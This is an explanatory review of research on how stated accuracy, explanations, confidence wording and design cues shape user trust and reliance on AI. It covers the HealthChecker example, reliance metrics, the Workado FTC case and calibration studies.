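# How stated competence, explanations and transparency shape user trust in AI, including deceptive systems

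## Trust, trustworthiness and how experiments measure them

User trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's belief, when something is at risk, that an AI system will do what they need. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and philosophy study how people form this belief, when a system deserves it and how it affects what people do. These questions predate today's AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that studies of computer-based decision aids in the 1980s found users accepting clearly wrong advice, while researchers partly blamed several accidents on operators who trusted their control systems too little. Most users can't inspect the inside of a system, so they judge it by what they can see, such as an accuracy figure, a confident tone, an explanation or a list of sources.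 Any of these can be true, selective, overstated or false.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes a hypothetical phone app, HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses for common diseases from symptoms, personal background and, if the patient consents, readings from health sensors. Its typical patient, Eric, wants a diagnosis a few times a year, has no expertise in medicine or AI, and likes trying new technology. If the app suggests that Eric's chest pain is a strained muscle, he can rest at home or go to a clinic. Going to the clinic would waste an afternoon if the app is right, but resting could seriously harm him if it is wrong. He cannot check the diagnosis himself, so he judges it by what is on the screen, which includes the design, a percentage next to the diagnosis, and perhaps a sentence naming the symptoms that counted most or a seal from a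 certifying body.

### Three things that come apart

Trust here is Eric's belief that the diagnosis is good enough to act on. Trustworthiness is how much the app deserves that belief. Reliance is what he does, whether he follows the advice or goes to the clinic anyway.

Risk is part of the definition of trust, because someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. The most influential account comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, expecting the other to do something that matters to the first, and distinguishes willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work on AI uses a later definition by the automation researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as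 the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Belief, willingness and attitude are not quite the same psychologically, but every version treats trust as a mental state, separate from behaviour.

Separating trust from trustworthiness matters because people can trust a bad system, and can give up on a good one after watching it fail once. Reliance can also differ from trust. A user who thinks highly of a system may still do the task themselves when a mistake would be serious, and a user who does not trust it may follow its advice because time is short or no alternative is available. Mayer and colleagues give an example involving people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm. For software, Mehrotra and colleagues cite an early study from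 1994, in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its actual reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. These are working definitions. Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers have no consensus on what appropriate trust is and often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

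### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of earlier accounts of what makes someone trustworthy to three characteristics. Ability is the skills that give a party influence in a specific domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not integrity, since a party can be consistently selfish. For the same reason, predictability is not trust. Employees won't bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes whoever delivers it.

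Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with high integrity may lack the knowledge to help. One with both knowledge and integrity may have no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor without ability could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people about the mistake. Ability, benevolence and integrity vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Trust also depends on the person's own propensity to trust, which matters most before there is any evidence about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when third parties can vouch for it, and benevolence to matter more as experience accumulates.

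To apply this model to machines, automation researchers recast ability as performance (what the system does), integrity as process (how it works) and benevolence as purpose (why someone built it). Benevolence is harder to transfer than ability because a program has no attachment to anybody, so Liao and Sundar locate it in the intentions behind the technology. Similarly, *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, by Singh and Mayer, applies the model, which Mayer helped create, to the AI together with the organisation that runs it. In its hypothetical example, a bank's AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who disapprove of that preference could see the system as benevolent towards them but low in integrity.

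Researchers in explainable AI, who develop methods for showing why a system produced an output, kept ability but called it competence, and divided integrity into parts that a designer could show on a screen. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) lists those parts as honesty, transparency and fairness, and cites evidence that people judge chatbots much as they judge other people, by integrity and competence. The list has some basis in the 1995 model, in which Mayer and colleagues included fairness, promise-keeping and the match between words and actions under integrity. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested explanations that express honesty, transparency and fairness.

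So competence, transparency, honesty and fairness became the usual prerequisites of trust in AI. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock object that the people who propose such criteria have not explained why meeting them makes a system worthy of trust. Transparency is the clearest problem. Competence and fairness are qualities of a system's decisions, whereas transparency lets users find out about those qualities, and what they find out may be bad. Liao and Sundar likewise treat transparency as allowing users to judge whether to trust a system, without justifying a favourable judgement. For example, an app that shows Eric how it confuses heart trouble with muscle strain is transparent, but he should not follow its advice.

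### From signal to judgement

A trust signal is anything a user sees and takes as evidence of trustworthiness. Liao and Sundar call it a trustworthiness cue, and their MATCH model traces how it gets from the system to the user's judgment. The model starts with the underlying AI's ability, the intentions behind it and the integrity of its process. Users don't see these directly, only what the system displays. Liao and Sundar sort these displays into AI-generated content (such as a diagnosis), transparency (accuracy figures, explanations, documentation) and interaction (the app's look, customisation options, other people's reviews). Each display supplies cues, which users process in one of two ways.

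People process information systematically when they examine it and reason about it, and heuristically when they apply a rule of thumb. Under the authority heuristic, they trust a system because a regulator has certified it. Under the explainability heuristic, they assume that a system that offers explanations is capable, whatever the explanations contain. People, including Eric on most days, use such rules when they lack the ability or motivation to process information systematically. Liao and Sundar also consider the patients' doctors, who know medicine and are usually cautious about AI, so the same explanation could inform a doctor but only reassure a patient. Rules of thumb can still be sensible, such as trusting a certificate when the certifying body does its job.

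Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the system's makers use it truthfully, it reflects an attribute relevant to trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to judge that attribute accurately. To guard against makers who cheat, they borrow from evolutionary psychology the idea that signals stay reliable when faking them takes too many resources. An accuracy figure is easy to display, but a record of audits or a certificate from an established review board takes time and money, and is harder for the maker of a poor system to obtain. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that small firms may be unable to afford these signals, however good their systems are.

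MATCH concentrates on what goes on in the user's mind. The trustworthiness assessment model of Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, adds an account of where an assessment can go wrong, adapted from psychological work on how people judge one another's personalities. Four conditions decide how close a user's estimate comes to the truth:

- Relevance: the cue has to vary with actual trustworthiness. Test performance does; a humanlike voice does not, since a designer can add one to any system.
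- Availability: the user has to have access to the cue. The quality of the training data is highly relevant, and users can seldom examine it.
- Detection: the user has to notice it. A link in pale grey type is available and easily missed.
- Utilisation: the user has to give it the right weight. Lay people tend to give a few personal experiences more weight than the results of large-scale testing.

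In the model, actual trustworthiness also depends on the person. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy. A novice who does worse alone may reasonably consider it trustworthy, while an expert may want 95%. The system's performance can also differ between patients with the same standard. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want melanomas classified with 90% accuracy, software that reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets that standard only for the first, and a single published accuracy figure would not show the difference.

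Many cues come from other people, such as a developer's test results, a certifier's label, a manager's recommendation or a colleague's praise. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. If Alice approves a system because it is fast, and Bob takes her approval to mean that it protects his data, he has been misled even though her report was honest. Secondary cues can also be deliberately false, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Both models are conceptual: they organise earlier findings and show where to look for a fault, but they don't predict how much a given signal will change a given user's trust.

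### One design choice, three results

Designers have often added trust signals on the theory that more signals produce more trust. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and distilled nine common claims of this kind, including that high accuracy, explanations, displays of uncertainty and attractive design all foster trust. They compare each design choice to a knob that informs users at a suitable setting but confuses them if turned too far, and that a malicious designer can use to deceive them. They call a design element "trust junk" if it raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. Examples can include respected logos around a chart or a button that does nothing except make users feel in control.

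Wall and colleagues' running example is an "AI Broker" that recommends insurance policies. It could show how satisfied similar customers were, how it reached its recommendation, how likely the user is to ever make a claim and where its data came from. All of this is worth knowing, but it is more than most people will read. Overloaded users then look for something simple, such as a five-star rating. The stars are informative if they summarise the experience of comparable customers, but even accurate stars distort the user's judgement if they draw attention away from everything else that matters. A dishonest broker can give five stars to the policy it wants to sell, and Wall and colleagues point out that a well-meaning designer who likes the stars for their clarity may have much the same effect on users.

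They support the argument with an experiment on COVID-19 forecasts. Online participants looked at charts of expected deaths in the United States, rated how trustworthy each chart was and predicted the trend for the next two weeks. They most trusted charts with either a single line or one shaded band for a 95% confidence interval, but made poor predictions from them. When the researchers kept the band and changed its label to 25%, 50% or 99%, trust did not change in proportion. One participant said that a single line or band "conveys more confidence in the idea of the prediction models". Charts with several separate forecasts did better. Trust and correct predictions rose together until there were about six to nine lines, then levelled off. High trust in the plainest charts therefore did not show that people had understood the forecast, and recording only trust ratings would have led to the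 wrong choice of design.

### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

Most studies nevertheless record ratings. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common is a 12-item scale from 2000, written for automation, with seven items about trust and five about distrust. Its designers treated distrust as the low end of trust, and many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 participants interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and found that the answers fitted two dimensions rather than one. Averaging all the items can therefore hide the fact that a user is both impressed by a system and wary of it. Researchers also tend to reword the items, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and rarely check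 that the altered scale still measures the same thing.

Questionnaires measure what people think of a system. Experimenters measure reliance by observing what people do with the system's advice. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of tasks on which the user's final answer matches the AI's. Agreement is easy to compute but can be very misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 tasks, each with two possible answers, and two users do the tasks with its help.

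| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Agreement with the AI | 85% | 85% |
| Overreliance (wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice) | 75% | 25% |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected ÷ all right advice) | 12.5% | 0% |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 95 |

Both users agree with the AI 85 times, but User A accepts three quarters of its errors and ends up with fewer correct answers than the AI alone, while User B ends up with 15 more than the AI. Researchers can see this difference only if they count agreement with right and wrong advice separately, so an experiment on overreliance has to include enough wrong advice to measure how often users follow it.

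Agreement has another weakness. A user who would have given the same answer without the AI has not relied on it. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask again, and count how often people switch to the AI's answer when the two differ. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definition of reliance on this idea:

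reliance level = P(final answer = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ user's first answer)

Asking participants to answer before they see the advice makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Eric sees the app's suggestion before he has settled on his own diagnosis, and people who have to commit to an answer first may think harder about the advice that follows.

Switching rates also don't show whether users switch on the right tasks. Suppose A and B give identical first answers on 100 tasks, matching the AI's on 60 (55 of them right) and differing on 40. Where they differ, the AI is right 25 times and the user 15 times, so each user would score 70 alone. Both keep their answers wherever the AI agrees and switch on 25 of the 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 62.5%. B switches on exactly the 25 tasks where the AI is right, while A switches on 15 of those and on 10 where the AI is wrong.

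Guo and colleagues describe the difference by comparing a person's actual score with the best expected score open to someone who used all the available information perfectly. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. If the information on screen was enough to reach B's 95, then A followed the AI exactly as often as a perfect user would, and A's whole shortfall of 20 points is discrimination loss. The best score that either the person or the AI could reach alone was the AI's 80, so working together could have added 15 points, which is less than the 20 A lost.

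Rates of over- and underreliance can suggest the wrong remedy. A accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected 10 right ones, so the rates suggest teaching A to trust the AI less, but A would have scored higher, at 80, by accepting everything. Guo and colleagues found this kind of contradiction in the research literature, where a team's score below that of the AI alone suggests too little reliance while a count of the errors suggests too much. The rates also judge each decision by its outcome. If Eric follows an app that is right 95% of the time in cases like his, and it is wrong this time, he counts as overreliant although he chose sensibly. The rates are still useful for comparing groups that face the same advice, but less so for judging whether any one person was foolish to follow it.

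### Whether anyone can trust a machine

All these measures presuppose that people can trust a machine, which some philosophers deny. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) sets out their objection that trusting someone involves expecting something of that person's motives or commitments. AI systems have neither, so people can rely on them, but it is a category error to speak of trusting them. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits the work, so that a client can rely on him without trusting him. Being let down by a person is a betrayal, not just a disappointment like the failure of a device.

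Manzini and colleagues reply that trust in a system can derive from trust in the people who built and tested it. They add that users who know they are dealing with software still experience the relationship as one of trust, and are open to harm because of it. AI systems are also too unpredictable for reliance in the philosophers' sense, which rests on law-like regularity, and this kind of uncertainty is part of trust. The objection changes little for the experiments, which test whether people expect a system to serve them and act on that expectation at some risk. People do so whether or not the system has motives. The objection has more force against calling a system honest or benevolent in the way one would a friend.

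Pritchard accepts that people can trust objects, such as a parachute, but argues that generative AI doesn't merit even this kind of trust. Pritchard distinguishes reliability from safety, where an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly jams on every jump is reliable but unsafe. Pritchard argues that generative AI is also reliable but unsafe, because it produces fluent text without regard to truth and so can produce falsehoods. The parachute example is weaker evidence than it seems that safety matters apart from reliability, since a 1% chance of death is intolerable on the odds alone. Pritchard's lottery example is stronger. Someone who concludes from the odds that a ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but doesn't know it has lost until the results come out. Similarly, Eric might have good reason to act on a very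 accurate app's answer that his muscle is strained, without knowing that it is. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its answers against independent evidence, which for Eric means asking a doctor.

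## What users do with a stated accuracy

A stated accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right, as claimed by the system or its maker. It usually comes from a test on held-out data, examples that the developers kept back from training and whose right answers they know. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, point out that people deciding whether to trust a model have little other information. They may know something about the subject and may have seen the model make a few predictions.

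Eric, the HealthChecker user with chest pain, has even less evidence for judging the app's accuracy. Suppose its maker claims 90% accuracy and the truth is 80%. By the usual statistical standards, Eric would need roughly 70 diagnoses to detect the difference, and he would have to find out later whether each one was right. At three diagnoses a year, that would take more than twenty years. The stated figure replaces a check he can't do himself, and relying on it is reasonable if it is true and describes cases like his.

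### A claim of 50%

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are so bad at this task that, like Eric, they can't use their own judgement to check a machine's. The 1,600 reviews covered 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine ones from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers invented the rest. After training on 80% of the reviews, a simple program that weighs individual words correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320.

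Each condition had 80 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The review and the program's label ("genuine" or "deceptive") | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
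| The label and shading on the ten words with the most weight | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the program is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing participants the program's label raised their scores by almost 11 percentage points. Adding one true sentence about the program's accuracy raised them by nearly 13 more, although the labels had not changed. The extra trust was justified, and if anything participants trusted the program too little, since copying every label would have given them a score of about 87%. They followed the program slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was statistically significant in only two of the five conditions that Lai and Tan compared.

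Lai and Tan then kept the labels and changed the claim, telling different groups that the program was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Agreement with the program fell only a little as the claimed figure dropped. Even participants told it was 50% accurate agreed with it more often, and scored higher, than those who saw the label with no figure. They scored higher only because the claim was false and the program was really right 87% of the time. With only two possible answers, a program that was 50% accurate would have been no better than a coin toss, so agreeing with it more often would not have raised their scores.

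Lai and Tan connect this result to research on numeracy, which has found that ordinary people and even doctors struggle to interpret numbers and act on them. When they added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the stated accuracy of 50%, agreement fell by about 10% and the share of correct answers by about 7%. Neither result was then statistically distinguishable from that of the group that saw no figure. One possible explanation is that people who saw only "50%" took it as a passing mark without considering what guessing would score, and that the added words made them think of the five failures.

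The added words removed the boost, but people still followed a program that they had just read was right half the time. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because participants working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, but someone with real skill at the task would have done worse by deferring to the program. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, includes a model's performance among twelve kinds of information that people can understand without technical knowledge. But people may understand each word of an accuracy statement and still not see what it implies, which is a problem for designers.

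Lai and Tan also raised agreement without any claim about accuracy. When shading marked the ten words that weighed most in the program's decision, participants agreed with the label 78.7% of the time. When it marked ten words at random, they agreed 73.4% of the time, still significantly more than with the label alone. The gap of about five points suggests that people got some information from the real shading, but the rest of the increase occurred even when the shading was uninformative.

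Lai and Tan suggest that real shading may be preferable to an accuracy statement because it influences people less and leaves them more control over the decision. The random shading weakens this argument, since it also influenced people but gave them nothing to reason with. An accuracy figure is at least a definite claim that someone with access to the records could check.

### When experience contradicts the claim

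Nobody in the hotel experiment learned how well the program was doing. Yin and colleagues told people this halfway through a different task, predicting whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the other person again. For each of 40 real dates, participants read about the pair and made a prediction, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. All 1,994 participants saw the same dates and model predictions. Some read that the model's accuracy on a large set of earlier cases was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, while others saw no figure.

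During the first 20 dates, people followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stating 60% or 70% had much the same effect as stating no accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment, however, even a stated accuracy of 50% raised agreement with the model. The two experiments used different tasks, and Yin and colleagues had people commit to an answer before they saw the model's. There is therefore stronger evidence that stating a high accuracy raises reliance than that stating any accuracy, however low, does so.

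After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still influenced them after this feedback, but much less. It accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards. Offering half the participants a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either phase.

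Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read "95%" and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues analyzed the data for an explanation and concluded that people were probably comparing the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so even if 80% was lower than the stated figure, it was better than almost everyone's own score. Yin and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

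Two further experiments tested what happens when the model does much better or worse. In one, 757 people read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. After a score of 55%, the earlier claim no longer had a detectable effect. After a perfect score, people still followed the "90%" model more than the "60%" model. The other experiment had 1,042 participants and widened the gap between the claims to 50% and 90%. Both the claim and the observed score affected how often people followed the model, and the claim had an effect even after a score of 55%.

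These reactions were only partly sensible, given how much scores vary by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get between 12 and 19 answers right in about 98% of runs of 20. A score of 16 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence against a claim of 90%, and participants had reason to keep giving that claim some weight. They were also right to discount it after a score of 11, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do that badly less than once in 10,000 runs. But participants were slower to give up a claim that was too low than one that was too high. They should also have discounted the claim of 60% after a perfect score, because a model with that accuracy would get every answer right less than once in 10,000 runs.

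A stated accuracy may come from a test on hundreds of cases, as Yin and colleagues' did, but those cases may not be like the user's. The user's own experience covers the right cases but usually too few to judge accuracy reliably. Yin and colleagues therefore want designers to explain how uncertain a score from a few tasks is, so that people don't abandon a good model after an unlucky start.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. The stated overall accuracy still affected how often people followed the model. Among people whose model would get 55% of the first 20 dates right, those who read that it was 90% accurate switched to its answers 5.5 percentage points more often than those who read 60%, even though both groups saw the same predictions and confidence scores and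 had not yet received any feedback. Once people had seen the model's observed accuracy, it generally affected their trust more than the confidence scores did. Rechkemmer and Yin consider this potentially irrational, because the observed accuracy came from so few trials.

Both studies used a low-stakes task that took minutes, and a system that answered one kind of question. They do not show how long a doctor would take to notice that a diagnostic tool was less accurate than advertised. The doctor would have more knowledge with which to judge the tool, but might wait months to learn which diagnoses were right.

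### One error, early or late

Outside experiments, users are rarely told a system's accuracy. They see individual errors, and two systems with the same accuracy can leave different impressions. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a simulated classifier labeling 14 images. Some participants imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others that they were moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. In most groups the classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was either mild or severe, as judged by a separate group of people, and it came first, last or at a random point. Comparison groups saw no mistake.

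Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.27 in the groups assigned to mild errors and 3.03 in those assigned to severe ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Another, who had seen the error first, described the tool as going from bad to surprisingly good.

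In the military setting, a severe error at the end left trust 0.85 points below that of a comparable group that saw no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Timing may still matter there, because with 16 conditions each group had only about 23 people, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the effects of severity and timing each just passed the usual threshold for significance, but the extra penalty for combining them did not. Earlier experiments with robots also had conflicting results on timing. In one, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, while in another, severe errors at the start did.

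It makes sense for a severe error to reduce trust more than a mild one, because it harms users more and an accuracy figure counts all errors equally. It is harder to justify letting the order of errors affect trust. Unless the system is getting worse, an error on the fourteenth image is no more informative than the same error on the first. Freel and colleagues suggest that people remember recent events better, and that a late error leaves the system no chance to recover. They asked for a trust rating only once, after the last image, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants also had nothing to lose, so their ratings are closer to opinions of a classifier than to trust under risk.

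Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this pattern by arranging a system's outputs so that an interaction ends well. A demonstration that showed its one error first, followed by thirteen correct answers, would hide nothing but might still leave viewers with more trust than the same results would in another order. However, Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier research in which correct decisions did not fully restore the trust lost through an equal number of wrong ones.

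### True figures that mislead

Yin and colleagues gave their participants true accuracy figures. For the first experiment, they trained four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out cases, then chose 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions. A participant who followed the "95%" model more readily was therefore responding to a true figure, even though the other models would have given the same 40 answers. A model's accuracy also changes with the data used to evaluate it, as Rechkemmer and Yin note. A seller can therefore choose the most flattering test and still report a true figure.

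Users may not notice such a choice. Yin and colleagues cite a study by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people compared models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants generally considered how much training data a model had, who had made it and its stated accuracy, but less often whether the data were relevant.

The mix of cases in a test also matters. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use HealthChecker, of whom 950 have a strained muscle and 50 have heart trouble. An app that always answers "strained muscle" is 95% accurate and misses every heart patient. Another app catches 45 of the 50 heart patients but wrongly sends 95 people with strained muscles to a clinic. It makes 100 errors, so its accuracy is 90%, yet Eric would be much safer with it. Anyone who chose by accuracy alone would pick the wrong app. Users do care about the difference between these kinds of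 error when they can see it. In a survey that Yin and colleagues describe, people judging whether a classifier was good enough tended to give more weight to how many of the relevant cases it caught than to how many of its alarms were correct.

Even when the questions are fixed, a model's score depends on how the testers connect it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that the best scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

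The difference came from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and what information it retains between requests. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and were always at least 96% on the adapted one.

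Both results are true. The standard score lets a buyer compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapted score is a better guide for a customer whose software manages the model's memory as the adapted test did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. A reader who compared that figure with a competitor's result on the standard harness would mistake a difference in setup for a difference in ability. Neither score would help Eric estimate how often the model is right about chest pain. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

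### The Workado case

An accuracy figure that is true for one kind of material can also be false when a seller applies it to another. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, accused Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of making such a claim. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised that its detector could predict with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. This claim appeared in the seller's advertising, whereas in some experiments the system itself makes the claim, as with a chess adviser that overstates its skill. For about a year Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of the detector.

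Workado did not build the model behind its detector. Students in Norway developed it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. The FTC alleges that Workado took its 98.3% figure from those results, although its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. Workado also advertised the detector as trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the students had not used that kind of material to adapt the model to this task, and Workado had not run its own tests on it.

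The students had tested the model on non-academic text, and their results were public. Its best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts as AI-written. In its announcement of the case, the FTC gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text and compared the product to a coin toss, which confuses the share of AI-written texts recognised with overall accuracy. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. It would then have missed almost half of the AI-written texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would flag half of them. An editor trying to keep out AI-written articles needs to know how many the detector misses, while a student afraid of a false accusation needs to know how often it flags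 human writing. Neither would learn much from the 98.3% figure.

A customer could have found the problem by testing the detector on ordinary texts whose origin they already knew. A teacher can't use a suspicious essay as a test, because the teacher doesn't know who wrote it and so can't tell whether the detector's verdict is right.

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3-0. According to the FTC, the company may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers by email and report on its compliance. Each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. This gives Workado a financial reason not to display unsupported figures, but the order does not bind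 other companies that sell detectors.

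## Confident and hesitant wording in chatbot answers

A stated accuracy describes a whole system, while confidence applies to a single answer. If HealthChecker is right 90% of the time, that figure is the same for Eric's chest pain and another user's rash, even though the app may have much better evidence for one diagnosis than the other. A system can express its confidence in an answer as a percentage or with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". If it does neither, the reader can judge the answer only by its prose, and chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right.

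### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers as "90% sure". If 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, and it is overconfident. Nobody can check this from one answer, which is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore group many answers by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the expected calibration error:

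ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If the same chatbot labels another 300 answers "60% sure" and 180 (60%) are right, that group has no gap, and the error over all 400 answers is (100 ÷ 400) × 0.20 = 0.05.

A calibrated system may not help users decide which answers to believe. An app that is right 70% of the time and labels every diagnosis "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but the label doesn't help a user tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. Users also need discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

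### What the model computes and what readers infer

Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by calculating the probability of each possible next piece. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the probability it gave each option. This internal confidence often predicts fairly well whether the answer is right, but users normally don't see it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches readers. They used exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The trivia questions had no answer options to compare, so they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then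 estimated the chance that the answer was right.

Readers' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' internal confidence, mainly because they were too high in the case of the exam questions. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of only about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM2 on 50%. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because someone who rates every answer 20 points too high can still rank the right ones above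 the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the responses. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the phrase. Readers' confidence closely followed the phrase and also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase). On the exam questions, people who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at judging the answers.

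The researchers then used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the phrase fit, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models. Since every participant had also seen badly matched phrases, the result does not show how people would treat a chatbot whose hedges they had learned to rely on.

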